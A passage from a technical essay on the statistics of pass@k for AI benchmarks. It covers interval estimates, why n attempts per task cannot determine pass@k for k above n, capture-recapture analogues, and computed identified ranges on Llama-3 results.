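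Normal intervals fail visibly when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that some extended beyond 100% and others shrank to a single point. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did well in their simulations. The Wilson interval contains every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate. The Bayesian interval comes from updating a prior distribution on the data, and the prior they used treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

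The Bayesian interval did well partly because the main simulations drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. The Wilson interval does not use a prior, so it did not have this advantage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates and report that the Bayesian intervals generally covered no worse than normal ones, and often better.

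These results apply directly to pass@k at k = n, because each task then contributes a 0 or a 1. Suppose a system solves 27 of 30 randomly drawn tasks at least once in eight attempts. The normal interval for pass@8 runs from 0.79 to 1.01, which includes impossible values above 1. The Wilson interval runs from 0.74 to 0.97, and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 0.74 to 0.96.

For smaller k, the per-task estimates take values between 0 and 1, so neither simple formula fits. The closest experiment by Bowyer and colleagues simulates clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Each passage has its own success rate, so passages correspond to tasks and questions to attempts. With little data, standard errors adjusted for clustering still gave poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well. But the experiment estimated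 the average success rate, not pass@k, and the model assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Direct estimation avoids that kind of assumption about F. Resampling whole tasks is simpler and should work well with several hundred tasks, but with 20 or 30, any interval for intermediate k is approximate.

### The proposal to replace pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop using pass@k to compare models because it is noisy, especially when k is close to n, lacks a formula for its variance, and cannot handle partial credit. The paper instead proposes a Bayesian estimate of the average success probability, with an uncertainty interval. Each question starts with a uniform prior, so c successes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), and the benchmark score is the average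 over questions. The paper proves that this score ranks models in the same order as the ordinary average pass rate, so its advantages over that rate are the interval and the handling of graded answers.

Their main experiment used four sets of mathematics contest problems, and each model attempted every question 80 times. They ranked the models by average pass rate over all 80 attempts and used this ranking as the reference. They measured how closely rankings from fewer attempts agreed with it using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With ten attempts, the Bayesian ranking had a τ above 0.9 on all four sets, while rankings by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 agreed less closely with the reference at every number of attempts. With 11 models, the Bayesian ranking converged to the reference order after about 44 attempts on one contest and 27 on another, compared with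 about 70 and 49 for the best of the pass@k rankings.

This is good evidence against using pass@k to find the model with the highest pass@1, but weaker evidence against pass@k itself, because the reference ranking is based on pass@1. Two models can rank differently at different k. For example, a model that solves every task with probability 0.3 has a pass@1 of 0.3 and a pass@8 of 0.94, while one that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.4 on both. Even a perfect measurement of pass@8 would rank the first model higher, which the experiment would count as an error. The experiment therefore cannot separate noise in pass@k from real differences between pass@k and pass@1.

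The objection about variance no longer holds, since Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula. They also recommend reporting average pass rate and pass@k together, because the two measure different things. In their fine-tuning comparison, for example, pass@1 rose but pass@20 did not detectably change, so somebody who can check answers and make 20 attempts would learn little from the gain in pass@1.

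Hariri and colleagues' claims about small differences are better supported. In a simulation with 30 questions, they compared two models with true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621. After 80 attempts per question, the better model came out ahead only 84% of the time, and it took about 199 attempts per question to reach 95%. These figures and their intervals treat the questions as fixed, so they do not cover the uncertainty from drawing a different set. Their advice not to declare a winner while two intervals overlap is cautious. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a difference of 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is enough to be significant.

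A uniform prior also becomes harder to defend as k grows. For a task with no successes in eight attempts, it gives an estimated p of 0.1, which may be harmless, but an average pass@8 of 0.47. That means an almost even chance of solving the task in eight more attempts. For some tasks that is true, but the eight failures alone give little reason to believe it.

### What zero successes show about one task

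When a task has no recorded successes, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero. Reporting "0 ± 0" after eight attempts would wrongly imply certainty. A better summary is the largest p that is still plausible given the data.

If the success probability is p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for p. For large n this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Pass@k rises with p, so the limit carries over directly:

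95% upper limit for pass@k after 0 of n = 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit for pass@1 | Upper limit for pass@k at k = n/2 | Upper limit for pass@k at k = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The limit for pass@k depends only on the ratio of k to n. At k = n it is always 0.95, whether the system failed eight times or eight thousand. To bring it below 0.05, the evaluator needs about 58 failed attempts for each unit of k, or 5,841 consecutive failures to show that pass@100 on one task is under 5%. (A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which makes the limits slightly higher.)

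The 95% guarantee applies to a task chosen in advance, not to one picked because it had no successes. Suppose every task in a large benchmark has p = 0.4. About 1.7% of them will have no successes in eight samples, and the calculated upper limit of 0.31 will be too low for all of those.

A sample can give a good estimate of pass@k for a whole benchmark even if it provides little information about each unsolved task. If 200 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks have no success in eight attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.013. Another eight attempts might solve some of those 200 tasks and fail on some that the first eight solved, but the total would probably be similar. It remains unclear how many of the 200 tasks the system cannot do and how many it would solve with a few more attempts.

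## What the attempts leave undetermined when k exceeds n

An evaluator who has made two attempts at each task may want to know pass@3 or pass@10. The standard estimator is undefined for these, since two attempts contain no group of three or more. Software can hide this because the estimator has a shortcut that returns 1 when fewer than k attempts failed. If k is larger than n, every task meets that condition, so a program that doesn't first compare k with n will report 1 even for a task with no successes.

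Singh and Singh prove that the count distribution, meaning the shares of tasks with 0, 1, ..., n successes, does not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, so a better formula would not solve the problem.

### Three benchmarks with the same counts

Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each of a very large number of tasks. A third of the tasks have no successes, a third have one and a third have two. At least three difficulty distributions produce exactly these shares.

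| | A quarter have p = 0, the rest p = 2/3 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | A quarter have p = 1, the rest p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with 0, 1 and 2 successes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| pass@1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| pass@2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| pass@3 | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.778 |
| pass@10 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| pass@100 | 0.750 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

In the first benchmark, each task with p = 2/3 fails both attempts with probability 1/9. These tasks make up 3/4 of the benchmark, so they add 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12 to the share with no successes. The impossible tasks add another 1/4, for a total of 1/3.

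All three benchmarks have the same pass@1 and pass@2, but their pass@k differs from k = 3 onwards. On tasks where the first two attempts failed, a third would succeed one time in six in the first benchmark, one in four in the second and one in three in the third. Evaluators can tell which benchmark they have by making a third attempt at those tasks, but not by making two attempts at more tasks.

### Why n attempts reveal n moments

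The proof uses the moments of F. The j-th moment, m(j) = E[p^j], is the probability that j attempts at a randomly drawn task all succeed. Singh and Singh show that the count distribution contains the same information as the first n moments.

The share of tasks with c successes is the average over F of C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c). Multiplied out, this expression is a polynomial in p with no power higher than p^n. With two attempts, the polynomials for zero, one and two successes are

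1 − 2p + p², 2p − 2p², and p².

To average a polynomial in p over tasks, we only need the averages of its powers of p. With two attempts per task, for example, the expected share of tasks with no successes is 1 − 2m(1) + m(2), where m(j) is the average of p^j. The first n moments therefore determine the whole distribution of success counts.

The counts also determine those moments. With two attempts, m(2) is the share of tasks with two successes, and m(1) is that share plus half the share with one success. For larger n, we can count groups as in the direct estimator, but this time look for groups in which every attempt succeeded. A task with c successes has C(c, j) such groups of size j out of C(n, j), and the expected proportion is p^j. Averaging over tasks gives

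m(j) = Σ [C(c, j) / C(n, j)] × (share of tasks with c successes), summed over c from j to n.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses this rule to estimate moments from data. The rule works only for j up to n, because n attempts contain no group larger than n. Every polynomial of degree at most n is a weighted sum of the n + 1 count polynomials, so the counts identify its average over F.

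Residual failure is also the average of a polynomial. Expanding (1 − p)^k gives

R(k) = 1 − k m(1) + C(k, 2) m(2) − ... + (−1)^k m(k).

If k is at most n, the counts determine every term in the sum. At k = n + 1, the sum also includes one unknown moment. In the example with two attempts, m(1) = 1/2 and m(2) = 1/3, so R(3) = 0.5 − m(3). The three benchmarks have different values of pass@3 because their third moments are 0.222, 0.250 and 0.278.

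We can use Legendre polynomials to prove that, for every n, the higher moments can vary while the lower ones stay fixed. Let L be the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1, rescaled to the interval from p = 0 to p = 1. On this interval, L stays between −1 and 1, and its product with any polynomial of degree at most n integrates to zero.

Start with tasks spread evenly between 0 and 1, which means a constant density of 1, and change the density to 1 + εL(p) for some ε between −1 and 1. The new density is never negative, and none of the count probabilities change. But for every k above n, R(k) changes by

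± ε (k!)² / [(k − n − 1)! (k + n + 2)!],

with a plus sign if n is odd and a minus sign if n is even. This is zero only if ε is zero. Two different distributions therefore produce the same counts but different values of R(k).

The argument still works if the counts are compatible with an F in which as few as one task in a million comes from an evenly spread group. We can perturb the density of that group alone, which changes R(k) but not the counts. Such count distributions are interior, meaning that after any sufficiently small change to the first n moments, some F could still produce them. Singh and Singh use the general theory of moments to show that every interior count distribution allows a range of values for R(k) for each k above n.

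### No unbiased estimator for a single task

The same reasoning about degrees applies to one task. The expected value of any rule that turns n attempts into a number is the sum of its possible outputs, each multiplied by its probability. Those probabilities are polynomials in p of degree at most n, so the expected value is too. But (1 − p)^k has degree k, and two different polynomials can agree at only finitely many values of p. So if k is larger than n, no rule can have an expected value of (1 − p)^k for every p.

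With one attempt and k = 2, a rule returns a number a after a success and a number b after a failure. Its expected value, ap + b(1 − p), is linear in p, while the target, (1 − p)², is quadratic, so the two are equal for at most two values of p.

*V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, proves that the quantities with unbiased estimators from n success-or-failure trials are exactly the polynomials of degree at most n in the success probability. It also shows that adding randomness to the estimator does not add any others. It attributes the result to Halmos (1946), while the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Unbiased estimator* entry cites Kolmogorov (1950). *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) uses the same argument to show that if a system chooses the best candidate using J scores per candidate, estimating the chosen candidate's expected score without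 bias takes more than J scores per candidate.

A biased estimator can still be useful for one task, particularly if n is large, but averaging over tasks does not cancel its bias. In the example with two attempts, suppose a rule returns x, y or z after zero, one or two successes. Its average is (x + y + z)/3 in all three benchmarks, so it cannot equal 0.750, 0.909 and 0.987 at once, whatever x, y and z are.

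### How far the tails can differ

Singh and Singh give two constructions with 64 attempts per task. Both start from tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each number of successes from 0 to 64 has probability 1/65.

The first uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method for calculating the area under a curve from its height at a few well-chosen points. With 33 points, it is exact for every polynomial up to degree 65. We can treat the points as success probabilities and their weights as shares of tasks. The resulting benchmark has only 33 difficulty levels but the same count distribution as the evenly spread one. Its hardest level contains 0.33% of the tasks, each with p of about 0.0013.

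The second construction is the Legendre perturbation with ε = 0.8. This table gives the expected number of tasks per million that remain unsolved after k attempts.

| k | Evenly spread | 33 difficulty levels | Legendre perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15,385 | 15,385 | 15,385 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 919 | 988 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.008 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 10 | effectively 0 | 2.3 |

For the evenly spread tasks, R(k) is 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many failures. For the benchmark with 33 difficulty levels, failures eventually decline exponentially, because every task has at least the hardest level's chance of success on each new attempt. Yet R(1,000) differs by only 8% between the two benchmarks, even though 1,000 is more than 15 times the number of attempts made. The theorem shows that the counts do not determine R(1,000), but the width of the range they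 leave depends on the counts.

The behaviour of R(k) at very large k depends on F near p = 0. Suppose the share of tasks with success probability below x is approximately Cx^α when x is small. R(k) then eventually falls in proportion to Ck^(−α), so the tail exponent α determines how quickly failures decline and the tail constant C scales their number. Evenly spread tasks have α = 1 and C = 1. The Legendre perturbation keeps α = 1 but lowers C to 0.2, so it eventually leaves a fifth as many tasks unsolved as the even spread does.

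The exponent α can also change. Singh and Singh start with the density 2p, for which α = 2, and add a very small multiple of a Legendre polynomial. The new density is still smooth and gives the same counts, but its α is 1. With 64 attempts per task and the largest multiple that their proof allows, the two densities' values of R(k) differ by less than 1% at k = 1,000 and by a factor of more than 100 at k = 1,000,000.

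An analyst therefore cannot determine a tail exponent or constant from the counts. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute power-law scaling to a tail of this kind in F. They may be right about the systems they studied, but the distribution of counts from a fixed number of attempts does not by itself establish such a tail.

The counts also don't determine the share of impossible tasks. In the example with two attempts, the share could be 25% or zero. More attempts reduce this uncertainty. If the counts are spread evenly, the largest compatible share is 4% with eight attempts per task and about 0.09% with 64. The smallest compatible share is still zero, as it is for every interior count distribution.

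### Counts that fit only one difficulty distribution

Some count distributions determine F completely. Tian and colleagues give the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice, in which a quarter show two heads, half show one head and a quarter show none. The average p is 1/2 and the average p² is 1/4, so the variance of p is zero and every coin must have p = 1/2. Pass@k is therefore 1 − 0.5^k for every k.

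The same argument works for any F with a small number of difficulty levels. Suppose the tasks have only eight distinct success probabilities, and the evaluator makes 16 attempts at each task. The product of the squared differences between p and each of these eight values is a polynomial of degree 16, so the counts identify its average. The polynomial is never negative and is zero only at the eight values. Its average is zero, so every F with the same counts must place all its tasks at those values. The moments then fix the share of tasks at each value.

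These exceptions lie on the boundary of the possible count distributions, and a finite sample cannot show that the true counts lie exactly there. Suppose one coin in a thousand can never show heads and the rest are fair. With two flips per coin, it would take more than a million coins to distinguish this set from one in which every coin is fair. After 20 flips per coin, however, the share that have never shown heads would be about a thousand times larger than if all were fair.

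Outside knowledge may still favour a boundary case. Tian and colleagues studied the sex of puppies in about 8,000 litters recorded by the Norwegian Kennel Club. They estimated the average p as 0.497 and the average p² as 0.249, and could not distinguish these results from a probability of 1/2 in every litter. Biology gives some reason to expect that value, but few evaluators have a comparable reason to expect every task in a benchmark to be equally hard.

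### Labelled tasks and correlated attempts

The theorem concerns randomly drawn tasks, or counts pooled across tasks. Singh and Singh point out that a fixed benchmark with labelled tasks is formally different. Each task has its own unknown p, and the distribution of its success count identifies that p, because the expected count is np. Knowing every task's p would determine the benchmark's pass@k for all k.

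In practice, we can learn very little of this from one short run. Identification assumes that we know the whole distribution of each task's count, but a single run provides only one draw from it. After two failures on a task, the 95% upper limit for p is 0.78, so the task's pass@10 could be anything from zero to nearly 1. Adding tasks does not help, because each new task has its own unknown p. Repeating the run on the same tasks would help, but ten repeats of a two-attempt run amount to 20 attempts per task, which is enough to estimate pass@10 directly.

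Correlated attempts need a different model. Singh and Singh note that independence with a constant p follows from de Finetti's theorem if the order of attempts carries no information and the sequence could continue indefinitely. It may not hold if the sequence has a fixed end. For example, a system might try three candidate programs, one of them correct, in random order without repeating any. Two attempts would then include exactly one success two-thirds of the time. Independent attempts with a constant p would do so at most half the time, so no F fits these counts. Pass@3 is 1, but the evaluator would have to know how the system works to conclude that.

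Singh and Singh also warn that making extra attempts at hard tasks does not by itself identify pass@k at large k.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Statisticians have studied the same model for decades as binomial mixtures. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) traces one line of this work to F. M. Lord's research on psychological tests in the 1960s. Lord wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each answered only a few questions. His test-takers correspond to tasks, and their answers to attempts.

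The mathematical question is a version of the Hausdorff moment problem, named after Felix Hausdorff's work in 1921. Many distributions between 0 and 1 usually share the same first n moments, but only one matches the full sequence of moments. This is why increasing n gradually reveals F.

Tian and colleagues show that this limits any method of recovering F. They measure error as the average distance the success probabilities must move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. With n attempts per task, every method has an expected error above 1/(4n) for some F, no matter how many tasks there are.

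Recovery can still work well for many purposes. Tian and colleagues estimated how the chance of delay varied across 25,156 airline flights, using six or ten records per flight. The results closely matched the distribution calculated from at least 50 records per flight.

An estimate that is close by this measure can still forecast pass@k poorly. Suppose it puts 1% of tasks at p = 0.001 when they are really impossible. Setting p to zero for those tasks lowers the average success probability by only 0.00001. But after 1,000 attempts per task, they would add 0.37 percentage points to the failure rate under the estimate and 1 percentage point in reality.

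Ecologists face a related problem when they estimate the size of an animal population by repeated trapping. Animals correspond to tasks, and trapping sessions to attempts. Some animals are easier to catch than others, and the ecologist wants to know how many were never caught. Dorazio and Royle (2003), in *Mixture Models for Estimating the Size of a Closed Population*, fitted the same kinds of model to recaptured snowshoe hares and to counts of bird species, where the unknown is the number of species nobody has recorded.

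*A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* (Huggins, 2001) concluded that unequal capture probabilities make population size unidentifiable without further conditions. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models could predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Excluding animals that are almost impossible to catch does not solve the problem. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) constructed two distributions of capture probability for six trapping sessions in which every animal had at least a 5% chance of capture overall. Both gave identical observed capture frequencies, but for every 100 animals caught, one implied 22 unseen animals and the other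 15.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that Link was right in general, but that the problem disappears if the analyst assumes a sufficiently restricted family of distributions. Three trapping sessions are enough if capture probabilities follow a beta distribution. If the animals fall into at most m groups with different capture probabilities, 2m sessions are necessary and sufficient.

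In a response printed with Holzmann and colleagues' paper, Link objected that the data do not show which family to choose. Suppose animals are trapped in four sessions. In one population, three quarters of the animals have a capture probability of 1/4 and the rest have 3/4. In another, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2. In both cases, the expected numbers of animals caught one, two, three and four times are in the ratio 28:18:12:7, but for the same number of captured animals, the beta model implies a population 50% larger. An analyst could get a definite estimate from either family but could not determine from the capture frequencies which estimate was right.

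Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that the total number of animals caught provides a little extra information. They simulated Link's two populations, with 384 and 256 animals, and used the full likelihood to choose between them. The choice was correct 41% of the time when the larger population was true and 76% when the smaller one was. Always picking the same population would give success rates that add up to 100%, so a total of 117% is only a modest improvement.

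Evaluators have an advantage over ecologists because they know how many tasks had no successes. Link's two distributions would produce zero successes in four attempts on 49% and 24% of tasks, so an evaluator with enough tasks could tell them apart. But when k exceeds n, different distributions can still fit the same results and give different values of pass@k. In the example with equal shares of zero, one and two successes, assuming a beta distribution implies that p is evenly spread, which gives a pass@10 of 0.909. If the analyst instead assumes that some tasks are impossible and the rest are equally hard, pass@10 is 0.750.

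## Computing the range of values compatible with the data

Two attempts per task limit pass@10 to a range but do not determine its exact value. This identified range contains every value of pass@10 given by some difficulty distribution that reproduces the observed counts. With two attempts per task, we can calculate the range by hand.

### A benchmark of 100 tasks

Suppose a system makes two attempts at each of 100 tasks. It fails both attempts on 30 tasks, succeeds once on 20 and succeeds twice on 50. Pass@1 is therefore 0.60 and pass@2 is 0.70. For now, we treat these shares as exact, as if they came from an unlimited number of tasks.

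To find the highest possible pass@10, consider what happens after a failure. First attempts fail 40% of the time and both attempts fail 30% of the time, so a second failure follows a first with probability 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If all the failures came from equally hard tasks, every further attempt at those tasks would also fail with probability 0.75, which gives

R(k) = 0.4 × 0.75^(k − 1).

If the tasks differ in difficulty, failures persist longer, because the tasks still unsolved are increasingly the hardest ones. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So the formula gives the lowest R(k) that the counts allow. At k = 10 this minimum is 0.030, so pass@10 is at most 0.970.

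The lowest possible pass@10 comes from looking at successes in the same way. First attempts succeed 60% of the time, and in 10% of all cases a success comes first and a failure second. A failure therefore follows a success with probability 1/6. The chance that the first success comes on attempt j + 1 is E[p(1 − p)^j], which by Jensen's inequality is at least 0.6 × (1/6)^j. Adding these up for the first k attempts gives

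pass@k ≥ 0.72 × [1 − (1/6)^k],

which is 0.720 at k = 10.

Each limit is reached by a difficulty distribution that reproduces the counts exactly. The highest pass@10 occurs when 53.3% of tasks have p = 0.25 and the rest have p = 1. The lowest occurs when 28% of tasks are impossible and the rest have p = 5/6.

| | 53.3% have p = 0.25, the rest p = 1 | 28% have p = 0, the rest p = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
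| No successes | 0.533 × 0.75² = 0.30 | 0.28 + 0.72 × (1/6)² = 0.30 |
| One success | 0.533 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.20 | 0.72 × 2 × (5/6) × (1/6) = 0.20 |
| Two successes | 0.533 × 0.25² + 0.467 = 0.50 | 0.72 × (5/6)² = 0.50 |
| pass@3 | 0.775 | 0.717 |
| pass@5 | 0.873 | 0.720 |
| pass@10 | 0.970 | 0.720 |
| pass@100 | 1.000 | 0.720 |

Every value in between is possible too. A benchmark with half its tasks from each distribution has the same counts and a pass@10 of 0.845, and other proportions give the other values. An evaluator can therefore claim that pass@10 is at least 0.72 without assuming anything about F, but would need an assumption to claim that it exceeds 0.9.

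A third attempt on just the 30 unsolved tasks would separate the two extremes. In the first case, each of those tasks has p = 0.25, so about seven or eight would be solved. In the second, 28 are impossible, so at most two could be solved.

Suppose instead that the result falls between the extremes, with five of the 30 tasks succeeding on the third attempt, so that pass@3 is 0.75. If we treat that value as exact too, the range for pass@10 narrows from 0.72–0.97 to 0.80–0.92. At the lower end, 20% of tasks are now impossible, 40% have p = 0.5 and 40% have p = 1.

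Outside knowledge can also narrow the range without specifying the whole shape of F. If the evaluator had good reason to believe that every task has p of at least 0.05, pass@10 would be between 0.81 and 0.97 given the original two attempts. The upper end does not change because the distribution that produces it has no tasks with p below 0.25.

### The general method

In the hand calculation, looking only at failures weights each task by 1 − p, and looking only at successes weights it by p. With two attempts, we know only the total weight and the mean of each weighted distribution, and the extreme case puts all the weight at the mean.

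If the number of attempts n is even, the counts determine the average of every polynomial of degree up to n − 1 over each weighted distribution. Gaussian quadrature finds n/2 values of p, with weights, that reproduce these averages. For n = 2, the single value is the weighted distribution's mean. To convert the result back into a difficulty distribution, we divide out the original weighting and place the remaining tasks at p = 0 or p = 1.

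This produces two distributions, called principal representations, each with n/2 + 1 difficulty levels (nine for 16 attempts, 33 for 64). Singh and Singh show that the one containing impossible tasks gives the lowest pass@k and the one containing tasks with p = 1 gives the highest. The same two distributions give the limits for every k above n, so an evaluator needs to find them only once.

The proof that no other distribution goes further uses a polynomial that touches the curve (1 − p)^k from one side. In the 100-task example with k = 3, write f for the failure probability 1 − p. Then

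f³ − (1.5f² − 0.5625f) = f(f − 0.75)²,

which is never negative. Averaging over tasks gives R(3) ≥ 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.5625 × 0.4 = 0.225, whatever F is. The two sides are equal only if every task has f = 0 or f = 0.75, which is the first distribution in the table. For larger n, the polynomial has degree n and touches the curve at every difficulty level of the extreme distribution.

When n is odd, one extreme distribution includes neither p = 0 nor p = 1, and the other includes both. With one attempt per task and a pass rate of 0.5, these are the two sets from the first example of identification. Every coin-toss task has p = 0.5, which gives a pass@2 of 0.75. In the split set, half the tasks have p = 0 and half have p = 1, which gives a pass@2 of 0.5. Pass@2 therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

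Singh and Singh calculate the difficulty levels with the Golub–Welsch algorithm, which reduces quadrature to finding the eigenvalues of a matrix. For large n this requires unusually precise arithmetic, because very different distributions can have moments that agree to many decimal places. On four real datasets, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was enough at n = 8 and n = 16, but failed on all four at n = 32 and n = 64. At n = 64, 50 digits worked for two datasets and 120 digits for all four. Increasing the precision to 300 digits did not materially change the results. When the precision is too low, their program returns no answer rather than a wrong one.

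A simpler method is to restrict success probabilities to a fixed grid and use an optimisation program to find the highest and lowest pass@k that fit the counts. However, a coarse grid can make the range too narrow because it excludes distributions with success probabilities between the grid points.

### How wide the range is on real data

To see how wide these ranges are in practice, Singh and Singh used public data from Brown and colleagues, who had recorded 10,000 attempts at each task. Singh and Singh selected the results for two Llama-3 models on the MATH benchmark, and for the larger of the two on GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and CodeContests (competitive programming). Each dataset has between 127 and 140 tasks.

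They treated each task's success rate over the 10,000 attempts as its true p. From these values they worked out the count distribution an evaluator would see with 16 or 64 attempts per task and unlimited tasks of the same kinds. They then calculated the range for R(1,000) from those counts alone and compared it with the value from the full data.

| Model and benchmark | R(1,000) from full data | Range with n = 16 | Highest divided by lowest | Range with n = 64 |
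|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.0673 | 0.000916–0.168 | 183 | 0.0663–0.0683 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.0314 | 0.0000289–0.0755 | 2,612 | 0.0308–0.0319 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.00214 | 0.00214–0.00476 | 2.2 | 0.00214 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 0.713 | 0.503–0.775 | 1.5 | 0.713 |

With 16 attempts per task, the largest possible value of R(1,000) is between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the smallest, depending on the model and benchmark. This ratio is a good measure of the uncertainty in how many tasks will remain unsolved, but it can mislead about pass@k. The larger model's pass@1,000 on MATH lies between 0.92 and almost 1, a range of less than 8 percentage points despite the large ratio. On CodeContests, where the ratio is only 1.5, pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 0.225 to 0.497.

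With 64 attempts, the widths of the MATH ranges shrink to about 3% or 4% of their lower ends, and the other two ranges each round to a single value at three digits. The method does not always give ranges this narrow, since tasks spread evenly between p = 0 and p = 1 still give a range 22% wide at n = 64. Singh and Singh picked the four datasets to contrast different patterns of difficulty and do not claim they are typical.

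The single value for CodeContests also depends on the treatment of the 87 of its 140 tasks that had no success in 10,000 attempts. The table's value assumes these tasks are impossible. Adding half a success and half a failure to every task's record instead gives these 87 tasks a small positive p and lowers R(1,000) from 0.713 to 0.678. So the narrow range shows that 64 attempts would be enough to recover the value implied by the assumed success probabilities, but it doesn't establish the true value to three digits.

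### One hard task on GSM8K

The GSM8K data contain one very hard task, which the system solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Every other task has p above 0.2, so after 1,000 attempts almost all the remaining failure comes from that task.

The range is so narrow because the hard tasks are isolated from the rest. In 64 attempts, a task with p above 0.2 will almost never have fewer than three successes. With unlimited tasks, the shares with zero, one and two successes would therefore come almost entirely from the hard tasks, and would show how common those tasks are, what their average p is and whether p varies among them. Here it does not vary, which leaves almost no freedom to choose a different F. This is close to the exceptional case in which only one difficulty distribution fits the counts.

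An evaluator with 127 tasks could not do this. All 64 attempts at the hard task would fail with probability 0.92, and they would also all fail if the task were impossible (p = 0). Yet R(1,000) is 0.0021 if p = 0.0013 and 0.0079 if p = 0. Evidence that all hard tasks have the same p would have to come mainly from hard tasks solved twice, which would be only about one task in 40,000.

### Simple summaries do not predict the width

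Tasks with p between about 1/k and 1/n should widen the range. The system will probably fail all n attempts at such a task but solve it within k attempts, so the task's exact p affects the forecast but barely affects the counts. For n = 64 and k = 1,000, these are tasks with p between 0.001 and about 0.016.

On GSM8K, tasks between those limits account for 100% of the failure at k = 1,000, yet the range is the narrowest of the four. On MATH, they account for 16% with the smaller model and 13% with the larger, and the ranges are much wider.

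Singh and Singh tested the idea more directly with an artificial benchmark of 128 tasks. Nine hard tasks stayed the same throughout. One had p = 0.0002, and the other eight had p between 0.0011 and 0.015. Only the 119 easy tasks changed, and they contributed essentially nothing to R(1,000) because each had p of at least 0.2. Each width below is the length of the range for R(1,000) divided by its lower end, so a width of 1 means the upper end is twice the lower end.

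| Success probabilities of the easy tasks | Relative width with n = 16 | Relative width with n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from 0.2 to 0.825 | 26.25 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two separate groups | 13.48 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | 1.67 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Between 0.6 and 0.825 | 1.53 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Between 0.45 and 0.6 | 0.94 | 9 × 10⁻²¹ |

Although R(1,000) and the hard tasks were identical in every row, the width varied by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ at n = 64. A rough explanation is that n attempts provide only n independent facts about F. Describing the easy tasks takes a few of these facts if the tasks are all similar and more if they are spread out, which leaves fewer to constrain the hard tasks.

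The number of tasks between 1/k and 1/n is therefore a useful warning, but an evaluator has to calculate the range to know its width.

### Why the calculated range is not a confidence interval

So far the counts have been exact. In practice, an evaluator has a histogram from a limited number of tasks, so the range calculated from the histogram's shares is itself subject to sampling error.

Sometimes no difficulty distribution fits the histogram. Suppose all 100 tasks have p = 0.5, and two attempts at each give 22 tasks with no successes, 56 with one and 22 with two. A distribution that fit these counts would need an average p of 0.5 and an average p² of 0.22, but the average p² cannot be below the square of the average p, which is 0.25. The formula for the lowest pass@10 then returns 1.13. Roughly half of all such evaluations would produce a histogram that no difficulty distribution fits.

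*Reasonable uncertainty* (2025), a paper on detecting discrimination, deals with the same difficulty in another mixture problem. One of its remedies is to replace the observed frequencies with the closest ones that some distribution could produce. The resulting bounds always exist but ignore sampling error, so the paper also considers every distribution whose predictions lie within a chosen distance of the observed frequencies.

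Replacing the frequencies without that second step can mislead. In the example, the closest possible counts may fit only one F, so the range for pass@10 is a single value. A chance excess of tasks with one success would then lead the evaluator to report no ambiguity.

The same thing can happen if the model of the attempts is wrong. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) warns that a misspecified model can produce an empty confidence region or, arguably worse, a misleadingly small one. For example, the system that never repeats a candidate program produces more tasks with exactly one success than any F allows. A very narrow range is therefore a reason to check that the attempts were independent.

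### Covering the true value or the whole range

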